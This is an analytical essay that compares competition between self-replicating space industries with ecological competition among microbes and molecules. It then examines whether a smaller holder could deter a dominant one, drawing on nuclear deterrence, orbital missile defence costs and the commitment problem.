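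### When both survive and when the first one wins

Gause compared the results with equations developed by Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. They extend the shared-pool model of two industries by letting each party affect its rival more or less than it affects itself:

dA/dt = g₁A × (1 − (A + αB)/K₁)

dB/dt = g₂B × (1 − (B + βA)/K₂)

K₁ and K₂ are the sizes that A and B would reach alone. α is how much of A's room each unit of B takes up, and β is how much of B's room each unit of A takes up. If α and β are both 1 and the two parties have the same K and g, this becomes the shared-pool model, in which the ratio of A to B stays fixed.

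The outcome depends on whether a few newcomers from one party could grow in a place the other had already filled. A can do this if αK₂ is less than K₁, and B can if βK₁ is less than K₂. In the table's examples, each party would reach 100 on its own.

| Can A grow where B is established? | Can B grow where A is established? | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | Both survive, at 67 each |
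| Yes | No | α = 0.5, β = 1.5 | A always wins |
| No | Yes | α = 1.5, β = 0.5 | B always wins |
| No | No | α = 1.5, β = 1.5 | Whoever gets far enough ahead wins |

In the last case, if both parties grow equally fast, even a slight lead grows until the rival disappears. A faster latecomer could still win if it overtook the leader before the place filled up. In the other three cases, a head start affects only how long it takes to reach the outcome.

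Gause's *Paramecium* were on the border between these cases. Alone, *P. aurelia* reached a level of 105 and *P. caudatum* reached 64. Gause estimated that a unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, and 1.64 × 64 is 105. Without losses, neither species would have displaced the other. In the equations, removing a tenth of each species a day lowers the levels they can maintain alone to about 96 and 56, and *P. aurelia* then always displaces *P. caudatum*. The faster growth of *P. aurelia* mattered after the food ran out only because both species kept losing individuals.

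### How early arrivals keep others out

When the order of arrival changes the outcome, ecologists call it a priority effect. *Priority effects transcend scales and disciplines in biology* (Stroud, Delory and colleagues, 2024) reviews how widely the idea now applies. An influential 2015 review by Tadashi Fukami distinguished two mechanisms. An early species can use up what later ones need, or it can change the habitat in ways that may hurt or help them. Either way, the early species has to grow quickly enough to have this effect before the others arrive.

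In *Priority effects drive strain-level community composition of honeybee gut microbiota*, Prasad, Santos-Matos and colleagues (2026) tested how much arrival order matters in bees with almost no gut bacteria. They fed some bees a mixture of 12 bacterial species, then three days later a second mixture of the same 12 species, but with different strains of most of them. Other bees received the two mixtures in the opposite order.

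A week after the second feeding, the bees' gut bacteria closely resembled those of bees that had received only the first mixture. Of the 19 strains tested, 17 colonised significantly fewer bees when they were fed second, and several were almost undetectable.

The second mixture arrived three days after the first, about midway through the bacteria's exponential growth, when the bees' guts were not yet full. The latecomers were in a similar position to a rival that reaches the asteroid belt while most of it is still unused. Bacteria can double many times in three days, so the first arrivals' lead in numbers could by itself explain much of the result. A week was too short to show whether the latecomers would have died out or kept a small share.

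Prasad and colleagues then left the early strain of one species out of the first mixture. The late strain of that species usually did better, but it still reached only 1% to 50% of the level it reached when it arrived first. Other early species, especially close relatives, seem to have taken up some of its room. Similarly, a late space industry might gain little from the leader's failure if several other early arrivals could expand into the gap.

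In flower nectar, an early species can change the habitat. Chappell, Dhami and colleagues (2022), in *Wide-ranging consequences of priority effects governed by an overarching factor*, found that a common nectar bacterium lowers the pH of nectar to around 3, making it about as acidic as vinegar. The most common nectar yeast grows poorly in such nectar when it starts from a few cells. In a survey of 1,152 flowers in California, bacteria or yeast often dominated a flower, but seldom both.

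The yeast could overcome the bacterium's advantage in two ways. A large number of yeast cells could grow well even in acidic nectar, just as a larger seed can make up for a late start. The yeast could also adapt, becoming more resistant to bacteria that arrived first when Chappell and colleagues repeatedly moved it to fresh acidic nectar over 60 days. However, the more resistant strains tended to grow slightly worse in ordinary nectar.

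### Surviving on the least

An early arrival can still lose if a later one needs less of a scarce resource. In a theory developed by the ecologist David Tilman, competitors use up a shared resource until only the one that can survive on the lowest level of it remains. Ecologists call this level R*. In a common version of the theory,

R* = H × d / (g − d)

where g is the species' maximum growth rate, d is the rate at which it dies or is removed, and H is the resource level at which it grows at half its maximum rate.

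Suppose a fast species has a g of 1 per day and an H of 10, while a frugal one has a g of 0.5 and an H of 1. Each loses a tenth of its population a day. The fast species takes over first and reduces the resource to 1.11, where its growth just replaces its losses. The frugal species can still grow at that level, so it spreads and reduces the resource to 0.25. The fast species can't replace its losses there, and it dies out despite having twice the maximum growth rate.

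Tilman's group tested the theory with two kinds of algae that need dissolved silicate. In *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* (1981), *Asterionella* displaced *Synedra* below 20°C, and the reverse happened above it. The results supported the prediction that starting numbers don't affect which species wins. They are weaker evidence that a species needing less of a nutrient can displace one that grows faster, because at 13°C and 24°C the winner also had the higher maximum growth rate. Hansen and Hubbell's 1980 experiment is stronger evidence for this, because the bacterium *E. coli* displaced a species that could grow slightly faster. *E. coli* won because it could live on much less of the scarce nutrient.

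For a solar collector, the equivalent of R* is the weakest sunlight in which it can produce enough energy to replace itself before it wears out. Present-day solar power, with Binder's energy payback time of 1.6 years, could replace itself in about 6% of normal sunlight if it lasted 25 years. Binder's thin, fast-copying panels, with a payback time of ten days and a life of one year, would need about 3%, so in this case the faster design also needs less light. But a collector with a payback time of 100 days and a life of 20 years would need only 1.4%, though its maximum growth rate would be a tenth of the thin panels'.

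### Self-copying molecules

Some molecules also copy themselves, and the way they multiply can protect latecomers. In 1986 the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski made a short strand of DNA that could copy itself without enzymes. Two shorter pieces line up along the strand and join to form a new one. But the new strand tends to stick to the old one, and neither can make another copy until they separate.

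As strands become more common, a larger fraction of them are stuck in pairs. When most are paired, the number of free strands grows only in proportion to the square root of the total. A hundredfold increase in strands therefore produces only ten times as many new copies, so growth is slower than exponential.

Szathmáry and Gladkih showed in 1989 that this lets all types persist. A rare type has a larger fraction of free strands, so it makes more copies per strand and recovers before it disappears. Manfred Eigen had earlier analysed molecules that grow exponentially while a steady outflow keeps their total constant, and found that the fastest-copying type replaces all the others. When growth is faster than exponential, a type that is already common can keep out even a better one, which is called survival of the first.

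The table compares these outcomes for a leader that starts with 90% of the total and a latecomer with 10%. Each unit of the latecomer's machinery is 20% more productive. The total stays fixed, and old copies are continually lost. The exponent is p in the growth equation dx/dt = k x^p.

| Growth | Exponent | Who survives | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential | 1/2 | Both | 41% |
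| Exponential | 1 | The more productive type | 0% |
| Faster than exponential | 2 | The type with the early lead | 100% |

In the first row, the final shares are proportional to the square of productivity and do not depend on the starting shares, so the latecomer ends up 1.44 times as large as the leader.

Space industries that could build only at the edges of their own territory would be most like von Kiedrowski's molecules, and those that could build anywhere would be more like Eigen's. Increasing returns that rivals couldn't share would make it more likely that the first arrival outcompetes later ones. The protection for rare molecules also has a limit, because extremely rare strands hardly ever form pairs. They therefore grow exponentially, and a slow copier can die out.

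### Sunlight, asteroids and the best orbits

Gause quotes the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who argued that living things compete mainly for the Sun's energy, because the materials they need are abundant. If rivals' solar collectors were mixed together in the same orbits around the Sun, they would compete much like two species of *Paramecium* in one tube. The rival that could replace its collectors fastest, or in the weakest light, would gradually take over, unless owners had a right to replace their own collectors.

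An early arrival would have a bigger advantage if competitors held fixed positions. Gause also quotes the botanist Frederic Clements, who described how a slightly larger plant takes more water and light and so grows more roots and leaves, which leaves even less for its neighbours. A leader that filled the closest workable orbits around the Sun would have a similar advantage, although a latecomer farther out might survive in its shade if it needed less light.

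Separate asteroids would make coexistence easier. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook summary of Gause's work, notes that *P. caudatum* died out when grown with *P. aurelia* but survived with *P. bursaria*, which ate mainly yeast. Tilman describes a more general result that any number of species can coexist if the resources they need occur in different proportions in different places. Asteroids differ in composition, so industries with different needs might each do best on different ones.

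Even if the first party to reach an asteroid took all of it, one party would not necessarily take every asteroid. Bacteria and yeast both remain common in flower nectar in California, although they seldom share a flower. But new flowers open every year, giving both new chances to arrive first, whereas the asteroid belt would fill only once.

### What owners can do that microbes cannot

A separate habitat protects a species only while its competitors can't use it. *P. aurelia* could not copy *P. bursaria*'s ability to live on yeast, but the owner of a metal-rich asteroid could buy or copy a replicator design that works on carbon-rich asteroids and expand there too.

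An owner can also plan for saturation. In Tilman's theory, a fast-growing species that needs a lot of food loses to more frugal ones when food runs short. A species can't change its needs quickly enough to avoid this, but a leading industry could, by building fast-copying machines while space was empty and replacing them with frugal ones as it filled.

Owners can negotiate as well. If they agreed that each could rebuild on its own sites, a slower party could keep its share indefinitely. An owner that needed a rival's exports might also have reason to keep that rival in business.

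An industry could restart even after losing every machine. *P. caudatum* could not return to a tube by itself once the last one had died, but an owner with a stored design and a factory on Earth could send another seed. The new seed would still need somewhere to grow, and by then others might have taken every good site.

Attacking a rival could also benefit the attacker more in space than in a test tube. When Gause put the predator *Didinium* in with *Paramecium*, it ate them all and then starved. An owner that destroyed its rival's factories would still have its own sunlight and raw materials, and could take over the rival's sites.

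## Whether a smaller holder could deter a dominant one

A party with most of the solar system's industry could profit from destroying a rival's industry and taking over its sites. A smaller party could deter such an attack by threatening more damage than the conquest would be worth. The smaller party's share of industry matters less than the damage it could still do after being attacked.

### Small nuclear arsenals against large ones

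*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States had about 3,700 usable warheads at the start of 2026, compared with 620 for China, 225 for Britain and 60 for North Korea. The American arsenal is about 62 times as large as North Korea's, and the American economy is roughly a thousand times as large. North Korea is still dangerous to attack, because a few warheads could kill millions of people.

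Glaser and Fetter (2016) explain that a threat deters if the expected harm from retaliation exceeds the expected benefit of attacking. They think US leaders would consider very few goals worth the loss of even one city. They quote McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who wrote that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history".

A small arsenal deters only if some of it can survive an attack. In the 1950s the journalist Richard Rovere argued that even a country with 10,000 missiles would be insane to attack one with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving such an attack, even in a very strong shelter. Any bomber that survived would still have to receive the order to retaliate, reach the enemy and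 get past its defences.

However, the attacker has to be almost perfect. If it had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of China's 620 warheads, about six would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be only 0.2%.

*Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013) argues that China relies on this kind of doubt to deter attacks. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that in each case China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. China apparently thought a modest chance of retaliation was enough. The fact that nobody attacked is only weak evidence that it was, because China's rivals may not have wanted to attack.

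### A threshold for deterrence

The smaller party can deter an attack if

surviving force × penetration rate × damage per hit > the attacker's gain

The penetration rate is the fraction of surviving weapons that get past the attacker's defences. If the attacker doubts that its victim would retaliate, it will also multiply the left-hand side by the probability of retaliation.

Suppose the smaller party's industry is worth 100 units, and the leader would gain all of it by conquest. The smaller party hides 100 weapons among 100,000 possible places, and each weapon can destroy 2 units of the leader's industry. A leader that is R times as large can attack 100 × R of the hiding places, destroying any weapons there. It can also fire 5 × R interceptors at the weapons that survive, and each interceptor has an even chance of stopping its target.

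| Industrial ratio | Weapons that survive | Penetration rate | Hits | Damage | Leader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 100 | 95% | 95 | 190 | 100 |
| 100:1 | 90 | 2% | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 10,000:1 | 0 | None left to launch | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With these numbers, the threat to the leader's industry stops being enough to deter it at a ratio of about 20:1. A threat to cities would work at higher ratios, since one or two hits could outweigh any gain, and the expected number of hits stays above one until the ratio reaches about 115:1.

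If the leader had a 10,000:1 advantage, better hiding places wouldn't be enough for the smaller party to deter it. Even if all 100 of the smaller party's weapons survived, the leader could fire 500 interceptors at each one. The smaller party would need weapons that cost about 10,000 times as much to stop as to build.

A very large leader also has less reason to attack. Conquering the smaller party would increase the leader's industry by 50% if the leader were twice as large, but by only 0.01% if it were 10,000 times as large. The leader might still attack if it saw the smaller party as a danger.

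The example probably overstates the leader's defense, because it assumes that interceptors fail independently. If a decoy that fools one interceptor fools all of them, 500 interceptors are no better than one.

### Distance, hiding places and regrowth

Distance gives the smaller party time to react. An object moving at 10 kilometres a second takes nearly six months to cover the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A laser beam covers it in eight minutes and gives no warning, but it spreads out and weakens on the way.

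Distance also makes reserves easier to hide. Keil and Oliver (2026) write in *How to Win a Space War* that spacecraft get far harder to track with distance from Earth, especially if they change course while nobody is watching, and that satellites generally can't survive a direct hit. Thin solar collectors would be at least as fragile, and the leader would have more of them to protect. Keil and Oliver are partners working on defence and space at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so they have an interest in military space spending, but these points are mostly basic physics.

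They also warn that it is hard to tell who disabled a satellite, or even whether anyone did. This could weaken deterrence on both sides, since a party can't retaliate against an attacker it can't identify. With three or more armed parties, a victim might strike back at the wrong one.

The leader's main advantage is its surplus. If it produces 100 times as much as its rival, 1% of its output equals everything the rival produces. It can build spare factories, interceptors and sensors over a much larger region, and put so many objects in space that the rival can't track them all.

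The faster a leader could rebuild, the less the threat of damage to its factories would deter it. A leader that lost 95% of its industry would need 4.3 doublings to recover. That would take more than four years if its industry doubled every year, but about four months if it doubled every month. The smaller party could regrow too, if the leader missed even one hidden seed factory. It could also wreck its own factories to keep them from a conqueror, but the conqueror would still gain the ore and sunlight.

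A threat to Earth would probably deter a dominant holder more than a threat to its collectors because, unlike collectors, people who are killed can't be replaced. However, both sides are likely to have citizens, allies or relatives on Earth. A smaller holder that threatened to devastate the planet would also be threatening its own people, so the dominant holder might not believe the threat.

### Whether control of space would weaken nuclear deterrence

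As long as most people live on Earth, nuclear weapons could protect a country with little industry in space. The security researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argue in an 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in November 2025, that AI can't give one country total dominance while its rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy says contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will risk more.

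A country that dominated space might be able to stop the retaliation. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) estimates how many orbiting interceptors the United States would need to hit missiles while their engines are still burning. The table gives the range of interceptor numbers across interceptor speeds and reaction times. It also gives the cost for a 30-second reaction time and the speed Lair, Lewis and Stein think most feasible.

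| Threat | Interceptors needed | Initial cost | Cost per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 fast-burning North Korean missiles | 958 to 9,141 | $24 billion | $6 billion |
| 110 Chinese missiles in one silo field | 5,950 to 33,007 | $118 billion | $1.1 billion |

An intercontinental missile costs very roughly $100 million, so the defender would pay about 11 times as much as China and 60 times as much as North Korea. The example above uses a ratio of 20. Lair and colleagues also assume a very low price per interceptor and allow only one shot at each missile. About a fifth of the interceptors would need replacing every year.

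These costs are a serious obstacle today, but a fast-growing space industry could make them affordable. If it doubled every year and spent a constant fraction of its output on interceptors, it could build 100 times as many within seven years.

China and Russia would have time to respond, and Lair and colleagues think both could easily develop highly effective countermeasures. China has already invested in anti-satellite weapons and in a system for bombarding targets from orbit, according to a report from the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025). Interceptors designed to hit rising rockets can't stop bombers or cruise missiles, which stay in the atmosphere.

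China is also enlarging its arsenal. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) think it is deploying some warheads on missiles to strengthen its ability to retaliate. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), even 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile. That would still be a considerable increase from a sixth today.

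The United States may not try to take away its rivals' deterrents. CGSR (2025), a summary of a workshop held by a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, finds no political basis for trying to take away Russia's or China's, and warns that Golden Dome can't give complete protection. That political judgement could change if protection became much cheaper.

A partial defence could still be dangerous in a crisis. Glaser and Fetter discuss an American official's claim from the 1960s that the Soviet Union would lose its deterrent if the United States could cut its own deaths in a nuclear war from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. They doubt any leader would start a war expecting that many deaths. But a leader who believed an attack was coming anyway might strike first to save tens of millions of lives.

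### How large an advantage would be enough

Jordan Stone suggests that an advantage much smaller than 100:1 might be decisive. In Stone's model of a race to build a Dyson swarm, the first mover has about five times as much energy as its rival near the end of construction. Stone thinks the first mover could use this energy to destroy the rival, perhaps with lasers or projectiles, but admits it is unclear exactly how.

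A rival that has prepared seems able to deter an attacker with a fivefold advantage. In the threshold example, 87 of the rival's 100 weapons would get through and do 174 units of damage, well above the attacker's gain of 100. The United States has six times as many warheads as China and still can't count on disarming it. Stone estimates that in a war between two stars, a defender would need only about a fifth of the attacker's energy, so a fivefold advantage would be roughly the break-even point. The shorter distances within the solar system would help the attacker, and a rival with no hidden weapons could lose everything.

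The political scientist Daniel Deudney is more worried about the harm any spacefaring power could do. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he warns that technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it, and that settling the solar system could produce hostile worlds with few restraints on violence. He recommends putting off large-scale settlement and strengthening arms control.

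Deudney's argument implies that even a small party could do enormous damage with each hit. This would help it deter a leader, but every other party would have the same power, so deterrence would have to work against each of them for as long as they all existed.

Avi Parrack expects that the United States would build the capability to dominate space but not use it (Forethought, *ForeWord*, 2026). Such restraint has some precedent, since the United States didn't use its early nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. But a rival would have to trust every future American government to show the same restraint.

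### Why a future leader's promises are hard to trust

A party that will be far stronger later can't easily make a credible promise now not to use that strength. The political scientist James Fearon described this commitment problem in 1995 as one reason rational countries might fight, even though a peaceful deal would leave both better off.

For example, suppose two parties dispute resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever wins. If they fought today, the weaker party would have a 40% chance of winning everything, so fighting is worth 30 to it (40 − 10). In ten years its chance will have fallen to 5%, and fighting will be worth −5 (5 − 10).

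A permanent deal that gave the leader 65 and the smaller holder 35 would be better for both than war, which is worth only 50 to the leader. But in ten years the leader could demand nearly everything, and the smaller holder would then have no good reason to fight. If the smaller holder expects this, it may attack now.

Robert Powell generalised the argument in 2006, proposing that war becomes likely when power shifts so far and so quickly that the rising party can't compensate the declining one beforehand. Replicators could shift power very quickly. If two holders started equal and the leader doubled every month while its rival doubled every two months, the leader would be 100 times larger in a little over 13 months.

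Compensation might be easier in space than in Powell's model, however, because factories multiply. Ten doublings before saturation, all the solar system's industry would be only about a thousandth of its final size. A leader that gave away a tenth of its factories then would give up very little current output, but the gift could grow into a tenth of the final total if the new owner expanded equally fast.

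### Shared ownership, inspection and early division

If the smaller party owned shares in the leader's industry, it would benefit from the leader's growth. But those shares would be secure only if a government enforced them, and the leader might control that government. Mixing both parties' machines on the same sites would be safer, since an attacker would destroy some of its own property.

Inspectors could check that neither side was building weapons, but they would have to visit often, as they would under an agreement to save less. They might also reveal where the smaller party kept its reserves, which would make the reserves easier to destroy.

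Arms control has a mixed record. A 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each side could still retaliate, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

Dividing resources early would protect the smaller party more, because it would limit how unequal the two could become. If the smaller party received a tenth of the asteroid belt and eventually filled that share with industry, the leader's industry in the belt could be at most nine times as large. In the threshold example, the smaller party can deter an attack at that ratio.

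The division would have to happen while the smaller party could still inflict enough losses to deter conquest. Even then, the smaller party would remain vulnerable until it had built enough industry on its share to defend that share.

### Keeping what it has but losing the rest

A party that can deter conquest may still be unable to stop a leader from taking everything unclaimed. North Korea's weapons may protect it from invasion, but they have not freed it from the UN sanctions that have restricted its trade since 2006. Similarly, a country might be safe from invasion while a leader kept it from launching anything into space.

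Exclusion is harder to deter because the leader can take unclaimed resources gradually. If it occupies a million asteroids one at a time, the smaller party loses only a tiny part of what it might have had each time. A threat to start a devastating war over one empty asteroid would be hard to believe. Glaser and Fetter similarly argue that a country's threats are less credible when it is protecting its allies than when it is protecting its own territory.

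The smaller party could improve its position by landing machines on many asteroids early. The leader could then no longer claim those asteroids by arriving first, and would have to attack the machines to remove them. This would work best while the two were still fairly equal, since a much larger leader could reach most of the asteroids first.

Exclusion could eventually make conquest possible too. Suppose the leader has 1,000 units of industry and the smaller party has 100, in an asteroid belt that can support a million. If the smaller party can't expand beyond its 100 units and the leader fills the rest of the belt, the ratio rises from 10:1 to about 10,000:1. In the threshold example, the smaller party could deter an attack at 10:1 but not at 10,000:1.
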